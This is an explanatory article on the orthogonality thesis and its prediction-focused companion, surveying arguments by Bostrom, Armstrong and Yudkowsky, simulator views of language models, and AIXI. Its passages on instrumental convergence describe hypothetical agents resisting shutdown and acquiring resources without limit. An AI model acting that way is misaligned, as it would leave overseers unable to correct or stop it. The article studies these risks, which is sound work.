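# The Orthogonality Thesis and the Prediction of Agents

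## Background: intelligence, goals and prediction

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any degree of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012, in a paper on the motives that advanced artificial intelligence might have. In geometry, orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Here the axes are a mind's capability and its goal. In 2022, a writer who uses the name janus proposed a companion, the prediction orthogonality thesis. It is the claim that a system whose only objective is to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the system's own power.

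Both claims depend on a few terms whose ordinary meanings are close enough to the technical ones to mislead.

### Agents and their goals

Russell and Norvig (1995), in the AI textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them. The definition is deliberately loose, so even a clock can count as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing and always moves its hands. They write that the concept of an agent is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and everything else. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) uses the narrower idea of an agent with a goal, and informally tests for a goal by checking whether the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice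 cream is one of its goals.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. The philosopher David Hume gives an example of an instrumental goal in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). A merchant wants to know the sum total of his accounts with someone, but only because the total tells him what payment will settle the debt. Hume also observed that such a desire lasts only as long as the belief behind it. Once the merchant learns that the sum will not settle anything, he stops caring about it. New information can therefore change an agent's instrumental goals without changing the final goal they serve.

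In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the end. The word often means more than this in everyday and philosophical usage. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a 2014 blog commentary, gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call this person irrational, whereas an economist would typically ask only whether the counting is consistent and well organised. The commentary places Bostrom near the economist, except that his intelligent agent must also be very good at getting what it wants.

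A program that plans routes for a taxi waiting at a railway station illustrates the idea behind the thesis. North of the station, a bridge is 4 minutes away and a market is 7 minutes away by the direct road. The bridge and the market are 2 minutes apart, and a harbour is 5 minutes beyond the market. South of the station, a quarry is 3 minutes away and a chapel is 6 minutes away. The quarry and the chapel are 2 minutes apart, and an airfield is 4 minutes beyond the chapel.

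The program works outward from the station. At each step it takes the nearest place it has not yet dealt with, checks every road leading from there, and records any arrival time earlier than the one it had. It deals with the quarry (3 minutes), the bridge (4), the chapel (5, by way of the quarry), the market (6, by way of the bridge), the airfield (9) and the harbour (11), in that order, and stops when it reaches the destination. A passenger for the airfield gets the route through the quarry and the chapel. For a passenger going the opposite way, to the harbour, the program runs the same five steps and then one more. It uses the destination only to decide when to stop. A faster search or a more accurate map would improve both trips.

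Russell and Norvig contrast a goal-based taxi of this kind with one that follows fixed rules for when to turn or go straight. Those rules work for only one destination, and changing it requires replacing them all. Much of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis is about how far minds in general resemble the goal-based taxi, in which the goal is separate from the rest of the system.

A destination sorts outcomes only into success and failure. A utility function is finer: it assigns every state of the world a number, higher for states that the agent prefers. When the results of an action $a$ are uncertain, the agent can weigh the utility $U$ of each possible outcome $s$ by its probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility:

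$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while the back road always takes 30. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway scores −24 and the back road −30, so the taxi takes the motorway. Now suppose the passenger has a ferry to catch in 35 minutes and cares about nothing else, so that utility is 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it. The motorway then scores 0.9 and the back road 1, so the taxi takes the back road. The traffic forecasts and the method of calculation are the same in both cases. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* makes the general point that an agent with an explicit utility function can decide using a general-purpose algorithm that does not depend on the particular function.

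Instrumental convergence often comes up in discussions of the thesis. It is Bostrom's name for the claim that a wide range of final goals would give intelligent agents reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their own reasoning and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi has reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would let it calculate more decimals.

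### Predictors and the characters they produce

In the formula for expected utility, the agent predicts what each action would lead to and uses those predictions to choose one. A predictor, in the sense that matters for janus's thesis, only assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what came before.

The main examples are language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the size of this vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the probability of each token in a passage, given the text before it, yields the probability of the whole passage, so a model that predicts single tokens also implicitly predicts entire documents.

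Developers train such a model by penalising it for surprise. The standard penalty, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a token that had probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one that had probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one that had probability 1/1024 costs 10. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the total is

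$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower this total across a very large collection of text. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A model minimizes its average log loss by matching the frequencies in the text, including how often people are wrong. If writers follow a phrase with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. The loss is higher if the model is underconfident (1 bit at 0.5) or overconfident (about 1.10 bits at 0.9). High probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase, because no term in the training objective refers to the world that the text describes.

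*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the log loss on an outcome is also the number of bits needed to encode that outcome, using a code built from the predictor's probabilities, so better predictions produce shorter files. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a language model is therefore also a compressor, provided that the sender and the receiver both have the model.

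According to Aboulalaâ, developers do not simply count how often each passage occurs because these counts would give probability zero to every passage missing from the collection. Nearly all possible passages are missing, since their number grows exponentially with their length. A trained network represents similar contexts in similar ways, so it can apply what it learned from one context to others that were not in its training data, instead of only repeating passages from the collection.

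*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the simple loop that produces a language model's behaviour. A program gives the model some text, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds that token to the end of the text, and gives the longer text back to the model. The loop can repeat any number of times.

Suppose the opening text describes a general who must take a bridge before dawn, and breaks off as she begins to give her orders. In the books and reports the model was trained on, passages like this tend to continue with orders that would help to take a bridge, so a model that has learned them well gives high probability to tokens that spell out such orders. Each sampled token is added to the text from which the model predicts the next one. After a few hundred tokens, the text contains a plan that suits the general's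 aim and is about as clever as the passage suggests she is. If the opening instead says that she must hold the bridge against attack, the same model with the same parameters produces orders that serve the opposite goal. The general is a simulated agent, meaning an agent-like character whose behaviour comes from sampling a predictor.

Chatbots can work the same way. Shanahan and colleagues describe turning a language model into a chatbot by alternating its text with the user's and starting the conversation with a preamble, written like a play script, that describes a helpful assistant and gives a sample of its dialogue. The most likely continuation is then what such a character would reply. These steps are enough for a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Commercial assistants also go through post-training, a later stage that often uses reward to shape the model's answers,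 and it is disputed how well the idea of a simulated character still describes them.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a simulated character's personality and aims as a range of possibilities that the text so far has narrowed. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. No object was fixed at the start, and the questions and replies only narrowed the range of possible objects. On their view, the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own, though the characters can appear to have both.

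### How the two theses arose

The orthogonality thesis descends from Hume's account of reason and desire. Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, contrary to the common philosophical advice to let reason govern the passions. In his view, reasoning discovers what causes what, but this does not motivate a person who cares about neither the cause nor the effect. He also held that a passion cannot conflict with the truth, because it does not represent anything. It can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a mistake of fact or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By this standard, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched has made no error of reasoning.

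Bostrom applied the same idea to machines, with intelligence in place of reason. He wrote that it is easy to imagine a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to bring about as many paperclips as possible. He thought Hume's theory supported his thesis but said the thesis did not depend on it. In the same paper he put forward instrumental convergence, crediting earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. Together, the two ideas explain why the subject drew attention outside philosophy. If a highly intelligent machine could have a goal as foreign to human concerns as paperclips, and that goal gave it reason to gather resources without limit, it could be dangerous without any malice.

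Bostrom's paper argued for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong defended it at greater length in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. He conceded that some readers would find the thesis too obvious to need a defence, but he had found the contrary view, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, surprisingly common. He concentrated on highly intelligent agents because an agent can always be made less capable. He argued first that superintelligent agents with nearly arbitrary goals could exist, then that people able to build a human-level AI could give it a very broad range of goals, and finally that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

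These discussions usually treated the machine and the agent as the same thing. GPT-3 did not fit that assumption well, because one network trained on one objective could voice characters with incompatible goals. In September 2022 janus published "Simulators", an online essay about what such systems are, which presented the prediction orthogonality thesis as a corollary of Bostrom's. The derivation adds one assumption, that it is possible in principle to predict agents. If agents can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and a predictor can in principle forecast what each would do, then sampling from the forecasts reproduces the behaviour of any of them. The predictor's power limits how competent the simulated agents can be, but not how incompetent.

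## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The term "orthogonality thesis" is used for several claims of very different strength. The weakest is about what is logically possible, and the strongest is a prediction about the machines people will build. A finding can refute one of these claims without affecting the others.

### Logical possibility

Bostrom claims that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A footnote in his paper explains that "in principle" means only that nearly any pairing is logically possible. It could still be hard to give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for someone who already knew how to make the machine intelligent.

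To refute this version, a critic would have to show that there is a large class of goals that an agent very good at prediction and planning could not have without contradiction. Ruling out a single goal, such as making paperclips, would not be enough, because "more or less" allows for isolated exceptions. Observing real AI systems could hardly settle the matter in the critic's favour, since finding many intelligent, kind systems would not show that an intelligent, unkind one is impossible.

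The order of the quantifiers also matters. The thesis has this form:

$$\forall g\ \exists a:\ a \text{ is highly intelligent and } a \text{ pursues } g$$

The thesis claims that for every goal $g$, there is some possible agent $a$ that pursues it intelligently. A much bolder claim is that one could replace any intelligent agent's goal with another without changing the rest of the agent. The online essay *Orthogonality is expensive* describes the thesis in roughly this bolder way, as the assumption that an AI's goals and its core intelligence separate cleanly. A commenter objected that this reverses the order of the thesis's quantifiers.

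*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, gives an example of an intelligent design that cannot be given every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Redesigning it to care about making diamonds in the outside world would not be easy. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that some other design could want diamonds. Similarly, a taxi that follows fixed turning rules cannot be redirected to an airfield, but another taxi can go there.

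### Agents that could exist and agents people could build

Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because it has exceptions. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, whereas Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" also suggests change. Armstrong leaves open whether an agent could become more intelligent while keeping its goal.

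"Can exist" might mean that the agent is possible in theory, or that people could build it if they could build AI at all. To refute the theoretical version, a critic would have to show that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue any of a broad range of ordinary goals. Armstrong points out that, if this were true, even a society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years to design such an algorithm would fail.

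For agents that people could build, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. He therefore falls back on a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on which final goals an agent could have. Suppose nobody ever managed to give any machine, whatever its intelligence, the goal of preserving the beauty of a coastline, because nobody could define beauty in terms a machine could use. For buildable agents, the restricted thesis would then fail for that goal. The weaker claim would still hold, because the obstacle would have nothing to do with intelligence.

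Armstrong names two positions that would contradict the fallback. Incompleteness is the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence of human design could have. Convergence is the view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the present range of human motivations. Incompleteness would be enough to refute him, although people usually argue about convergence. He admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness, since some kinds of goal might well be out of reach.

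Incompleteness would not necessarily be comforting, either. If no superintelligence could be cruel for cruelty's sake, but one could still want only paperclips or digits of pi, the fallback would be hard to defend, but most of the worry behind it would remain.

### No added difficulty

Yudkowsky's versions start from how hard a goal is to achieve. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so the goal is tractable. Other goals would be intractable whatever the payment. Yudkowsky's examples include making a cryptographic function of the state of the whole universe come out as zero as often as possible, and making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The difficulty lies in the goals themselves, so an agent's failure to achieve them is no evidence against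 the thesis.

An agent can still have a goal that is impossible to achieve. Armstrong imagines one that wants to disprove modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which human mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

The weak form of the thesis, in Yudkowsky's terms, is that because making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its ability to reflect on itself. The aliens' offer provides a way to compare the two. Let $B_{\text{paid}}(U)$ be the best result that any possible agent with given resources could achieve on a goal $U$ if it worked only for the payment, and let $B_{\text{own}}(U)$ be the best result from an agent that wanted $U$ for its own sake. According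 to the strong form,

$$B_{\text{own}}(U) \ge B_{\text{paid}}(U)$$

Suppose a superintelligence working for pay could turn an asteroid into a trillion paperclips. Suppose also that any agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that they are pointless, and that this blind spot would impair the rest of its thinking so much that it could make only a million. The weak form would be true, because the agent exists and makes paperclips, but the strong form would be false, because having that goal makes the agent less capable of achieving it.

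Yudkowsky accepts this as a fair test and adds another. An agent that modifies itself must work out how to keep pursuing its goal and what kind of successor would share it. If these problems turned out to be unusually hard for every goal except kindness to all sapient life, that would count against the thesis. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be true in practice and not merely by definition, so he counts only the difficulty of achieving the outcome itself towards a goal's tractability. Defenders therefore could not save the thesis by saying that the other goals were less tractable.

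"No added difficulty" refers to the thinking that the finished agent has to do, not to the work of making it. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), restates the strong form as the claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means. It adds that any given method of producing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

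### Uncorrelated in practice

The thesis can also be read statistically, as the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the AIs that people actually build. An observer could then infer nothing about a system's goals from its capability. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky do not claim this when they state the thesis, but it is a natural reading because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal". Any dependable correlation would refute the claim, whether more capable systems had better goals or worse ones.

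Even this reading does not imply that AIs will have bad goals. Suppose developers build 1,000 AIs, 500 highly capable and 500 not, and 495 in each group have goals that people are happy with. Then 99% of the systems are fine, and knowing whether a system is highly capable does not help predict its goals. That knowledge would be equally unhelpful if only 5 in each group had such goals, but then people would object to the goals of 99% of the systems. A forecast of disaster therefore needs a separate premise about how often bad goals occur.

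### The exceptions that defenders grant

Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic, one can construct a statement, called a Gödel statement, that the system cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Each time the agent becomes more intelligent, that version changes, and so does the statement the agent wants to prove. He classes this motivation as mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence.

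A simpler case is an agent that wants to be stupid. Bostrom notes that an intelligent mind able to modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted this. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent would have become intelligent. The wish can also be indirect, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. An agent with either wish might exist for a moment at any level of intelligence, so the exception mostly concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals last.

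Other goals are too large to use. Armstrong's examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and a goal that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. An agent could not function with either. This limit is generous, since even complicated human goals fit inside human heads.

A very simple system cannot hold a very complex goal. A controller with 8 bits of memory for its goal can distinguish at most 256 goals, which is enough for a thermostat but not for representing human welfare. Bostrom adds that the system may also need processing power, because an agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a 2026 post, argues that a similar limit refutes the thesis, because some goals do not fit into a world-model that is too simple. This would refute the claim that every level of intelligence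 is compatible with every goal, but Bostrom had already granted the exception in 2012, and Armstrong's version covers only highly intelligent agents.

Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing them.

None of these exceptions depends on whether a goal is good, sensible or worth pursuing. They exclude some odd cases, but not an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, and they give no reason to expect that a highly intelligent agent will be kind.

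### What does not follow

Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a premise for concluding that people could build a nice AI, and that if they tried and made a mistake, the AI would not automatically decide to be nice. The thesis does not imply any particular probability that an AI will have a bad goal, and it is compatible with developers succeeding in building AIs with good ones.

The thesis does not imply that all goals are equally easy to instil. Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with a human-like set of values. This is a claim about engineering, and it could be wrong without affecting the thesis. Armstrong says that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to work at instilling the goals they want.

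The thesis does not imply that morality is relative. Which actions lead to the most paperclips is a factual question, and a paperclip maximiser acts on the answer. Yudkowsky argues that it need not have any view about what is right, so its behaviour is not evidence about which goals are justified. A character in the dialogue that opens *Orthogonality* compares this to meeting an alien without a sense of humour, which would not prove that no jokes are funny. The thesis does conflict with the view that anyone who truly understands what is right must be motivated by it.

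The orthogonality thesis also does not specify whether a given AI has stable goals, or any goals at all. A commenter on the online post *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* complains that people often read stability into it. The commenter argues that the same reasoning that allows for a paperclip maximiser also allows for possible minds that are capable but whose goals drift, whose goals people can correct from outside, or that pursue nothing.

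### Possibility and probability in debate

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people concerned about AI risk often slide between these claims. It calls this a motte and bailey, which means advancing a strong claim (the bailey) but retreating to a more defensible one (the motte) when challenged. The motte here is the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is theoretically possible. The bailey is the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI or, in a more extreme form, that intelligence and motivation are almost independent. If they are independent and only a tiny fraction of possible motivations are compatible with human survival, a hostile AI can seem almost certain.

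The post's author ran two small polls to measure the confusion. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose an answer on which the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 picked options about theoretical possibility. Both samples were tiny. Some respondents to the first poll may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and an early comment on the second may have steered later answers. The polls left much uncertainty, and the author estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis believe the independence version. Two commenters said the post had corrected or clarified their understanding.

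The post also blames the original wording, arguing that Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" sounds as though high intelligence were about equally likely to occur with any motivation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this reading mistakes the meaning of "constraint". Byrnes is right about what Armstrong's sentence says, since it is about goals that an agent *could* have, but a hurried reader could easily misread it.

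Byrnes mainly replied that the "motte" is the real thesis, and that experts use it as one part of a longer argument. He accepts something like the statistical claim for the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, but human programmers do not pick at random from that space. Another commenter made the same point with cars, which could in principle have any goals, but one can infer almost nothing from this about the goals real cars will have.

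Much of the published case for AI risk distinguishes what is possible from what is probable. *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists orthogonality as only one of three sources of danger and states it as a claim about what intelligence can do in principle. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page in the book's supplement, begins with what a superintelligence could in principle pursue. It then makes a separate claim that AIs built with current methods can in practice end up with an enormous variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. That claim needs evidence about current methods, which the thesis cannot supply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion. It argues that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, developers should not be *extremely* confident before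 deployment that their own agent will not.

Critics also blur the distinction. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects a "practical version" of the thesis because it would mean giving up on education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Bostrom's version does not have this consequence, because a brilliant villain would still be possible even if education improved nearly everyone who received it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines the thesis as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory", then objects that separating intelligence from values is biologically, psychologically and practically unrealistic. This may be a good objection to scenarios in which AIs develop dangerous instrumental goals, since those scenarios depend on what happens in practice, but it does not count against the theoretical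 claim.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post, is clearer about its target. It concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible among all possible minds, but disputes that such goals would plausibly survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. The post also says what would change its author's mind, including evidence that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly.

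The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless, depending on how one reads it. *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* replies that the modest, defensible version rules out a view that people have held. Yudkowsky once argued for building a superintelligence as fast as possible so that it could discover the meaning of life and act on it, and reasoning about orthogonality helped to change his mind. Commenters answered that there are other ways to reject that argument, and that the thesis is compatible with any probability of a bad outcome from 0 to 1. Both sides can be right. The thesis removes one reason for complacency, the belief that intelligence by itself will lead to good goals, but the size of the risk has to be estimated by other means.

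| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal | A contradiction between intelligence and a large class of goals |
| Restricted thesis | Highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal of manageable complexity that does not refer to their own intelligence | Proof that, for a broad range of such goals, no efficient real-world algorithm is possible |
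| Fallback | High intelligence does very little to limit which goals an agent could have | Large categories of goals that intelligence puts out of reach |
| Weak form | For any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it for its own sake | A tractable goal that no possible agent could pursue for its own sake |
| Strong form | Such an agent needs no defects and faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal | An unavoidable loss of ability in agents that want the goal for its own sake, compared with agents that pursue it for pay |
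| Statistical reading | Among the AIs people build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated | A dependable correlation in either direction |

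## The arguments that any goal can go with any intelligence

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have offered at least eight arguments for different versions of it. Some concern only what would be possible with unlimited computing power, while others concern agents that could run on real machines or that people could build.

### Search can serve any goal

Bostrom's main argument takes one sentence: intelligent search for the best plans and policies "can be performed in the service of any goal". The formula for expected utility makes this precise. Let a policy $\pi$ be a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and let $h$ be a possible course of events. The agent chooses

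$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi E[U \mid \pi] = \arg\max_\pi \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h)$$

where "arg max" means the policy that gives the highest value. The term $P(h \mid \pi)$ is a forecast of what would happen under the policy, and the utility function $U$ does not appear in it.

The taxi that switched from the motorway to the back road was an example: its utility function changed, but its traffic forecasts and method of calculation did not. The general argument is:

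1. An agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility does as well as its forecasts allow.
2. Neither the forecasts nor the method of comparison depends on which utility function the agent has.
3. So replacing the utility function produces an equally good planner with a different goal.

Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true of an AI with a utility function, as long as the function is a component that the program uses and not just an observer's summary of the AI's preferences. He then sets such AIs aside because many designs, including neural networks and human brains, have no such component to replace.

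Even for explicit planners, the second premise is exactly true only when the planner can examine every policy. A chess program with unlimited time could search every line of play, and the same search would let it win, lose or move its king to a chosen corner. Real programs skip most lines, partly by estimating who is winning, and those estimates are of little use to a program whose only goal is to get its king to the corner. *Orthogonality is expensive* generalises this point using the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no search method beats the others on average over all possible problems. Planning equally well for every goal takes too much computation, so practical systems give up some generality for efficiency. The thesis, however, allows different planners for different goals, so an agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples can use different shortcuts. The search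 argument establishes logical possibility, but it leaves open whether good shortcuts exist for every goal on real machines.

### Agents with unlimited computing power

The best-known example of a planner that can examine everything is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, where a hypothesis $\nu$ is a program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. Its starting beliefs are a weighted mixture of them all:

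$$\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits starts with 1/1024 as much weight. Hypotheses lose weight when they predict observations badly. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because actions that reduce its uncertainty also raise the reward it expects later. One formal measure of intelligence is an agent's expected total reward across all computable environments and tasks, weighted toward simpler ones. By definition, no agent scores higher on this measure than AIXI.

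Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, by rewarding the agent when it achieves the goal. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of whatever reward signal it receives. So for any measurable goal, there is a theoretical agent of the highest intelligence that pursues it.

AIXI is incomputable, since no machine could weigh infinitely many programs. It can still support a claim about logical possibility, but it is not an example of an agent that could exist. Computable variants still need enormous resources. One of them, the Gödel machine, rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. A commenter on the 2012 online draft of Armstrong's paper doubted that such machines would be intelligent even with unlimited resources, because a formal system is limited in what it can prove about itself.

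Like AIXI-tl, AIXI can only have goals about its inputs. An AIXI rewarded for paperclips would get the same reward if a tampered sensor reported them. A commenter therefore rejected the draft's statement that AIXI works for any utility function, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead. It is hard to give AIXI goals about the world itself because its hypotheses are programs that may represent the world in completely different ways, so there is no common place to look up the number of paperclips.

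*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over the whole history of its actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy then exists. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. To show why a condition like this is needed, the paper describes an agent that gets a utility of $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing gives nothing, so no policy is best. The result greatly widens the range of goals AIXI can have, though all of them are still about the agent's own actions and inputs.

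*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI's performance depends on its universal Turing machine, the reference computer that determines how long each program is. Changing the machine can make AIXI behave arbitrarily well or badly, from which the paper concludes that intelligence depends on embodiment. AIXI's dependence on the machine is a good reason not to call it the most intelligent agent without qualification. It is a weaker objection to the existence argument, which needs only one version of AIXI that performs well for each reward signal. The dependence does not by itself favour some reward signals over others.

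Armstrong also describes a theoretical agent that avoids the restriction to inputs. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a decent understanding of physics, that calculates the future. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has some measurable goal. Because the supercomputer calculates what happens in the world, it could tell real paperclips from the false readings of a tampered sensor, if someone could specify which physical arrangements count as paperclips.

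### From unlimited agents to real ones

To reach agents that could physically exist, Armstrong gives the unlimited agent a design task:

1. An agent with unlimited resources and any chosen goal $G$ is conceivable.
2. This super-agent could design an AI that fits within the limits of our world and is as effective as possible at achieving $G$.
3. So a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal $G$ can exist.

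The super-agent itself can be impossible, in Armstrong's view, because it only serves to show that the design exists.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), provide a more exact version of the second premise that does not need a super-agent. For a machine $M$, a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ and a utility function, let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility that results from running program $l$. The bounded-optimal program is

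$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run. This set is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a huge number, but at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess. The same reasoning applies to any other utility function, including one that counts paperclips.

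However, the best program for a goal may still pursue it poorly. If some feature of the goal prevented every program of realistic size from pursuing it well, even the best design the super-agent could find would be poor, and Armstrong's conclusion would not follow.

The program that best achieves a goal also need not have that goal. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program does not have to represent it. If a factory always supplied electricity in exchange for paperclips, a program that wanted only electricity might make as many paperclips as one that wanted paperclips. Achieving a goal and having it are closer together on Armstrong's informal test for goals, which compares outcomes across different starting positions. If the environments varied enough that paperclips did not always bring electricity, the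 best program for making paperclips would have to seek them whether or not they did.

The step therefore shows that every goal has a best real-world agent, but not that this agent is highly intelligent. That requires a further reason to think that the best agents for strange goals are about as capable as the best agents for familiar ones. Yudkowsky writes that there is no known reason to expect realistic versions of agents that maximise worthwhile happiness but not of agents that maximise paperclips. This puts the burden of proof on the critic, but does not prove that the best agents for both kinds of goal are about equally capable.

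### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong tries to increase that burden by listing seven things that someone who denies the thesis must accept about some goal $G$.

| What the denier must accept | How much it adds |
|---|---|
| No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal $G$ | This is the denial itself, from which Armstrong derives the rest |
| A designer with goal $G$ and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to create one | Nothing new, since no designer can produce what cannot exist |
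| A highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to create one | It sounds less believable, but it also follows directly from the denial |
| A well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve $G$ itself could not do so | This is the hardest to accept, because people can organise themselves around very different aims. But a society working for a reward would have $G$ only as an instrumental goal |
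| The same is true of any alien society | It covers more kinds of mind, but nobody can test it |
| No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to follow $G$ | It invites evidence from real systems, though training an agent to behave as if it had $G$ might not give it $G$ as a final goal |
| No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one | A breeder could select for paperclip making, but might get agents that want the breeder's approval |

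A commenter thought that the entries about human society count against Armstrong's argument, because a society could accept very few goals as long-term aims. Armstrong could answer that the society doesn't have to endorse the goal. In his example of a strong motive, a powerful and truthful being promises to reward people if they design the algorithm and destroy them if they fail, and guarantees that nobody will ever run it.

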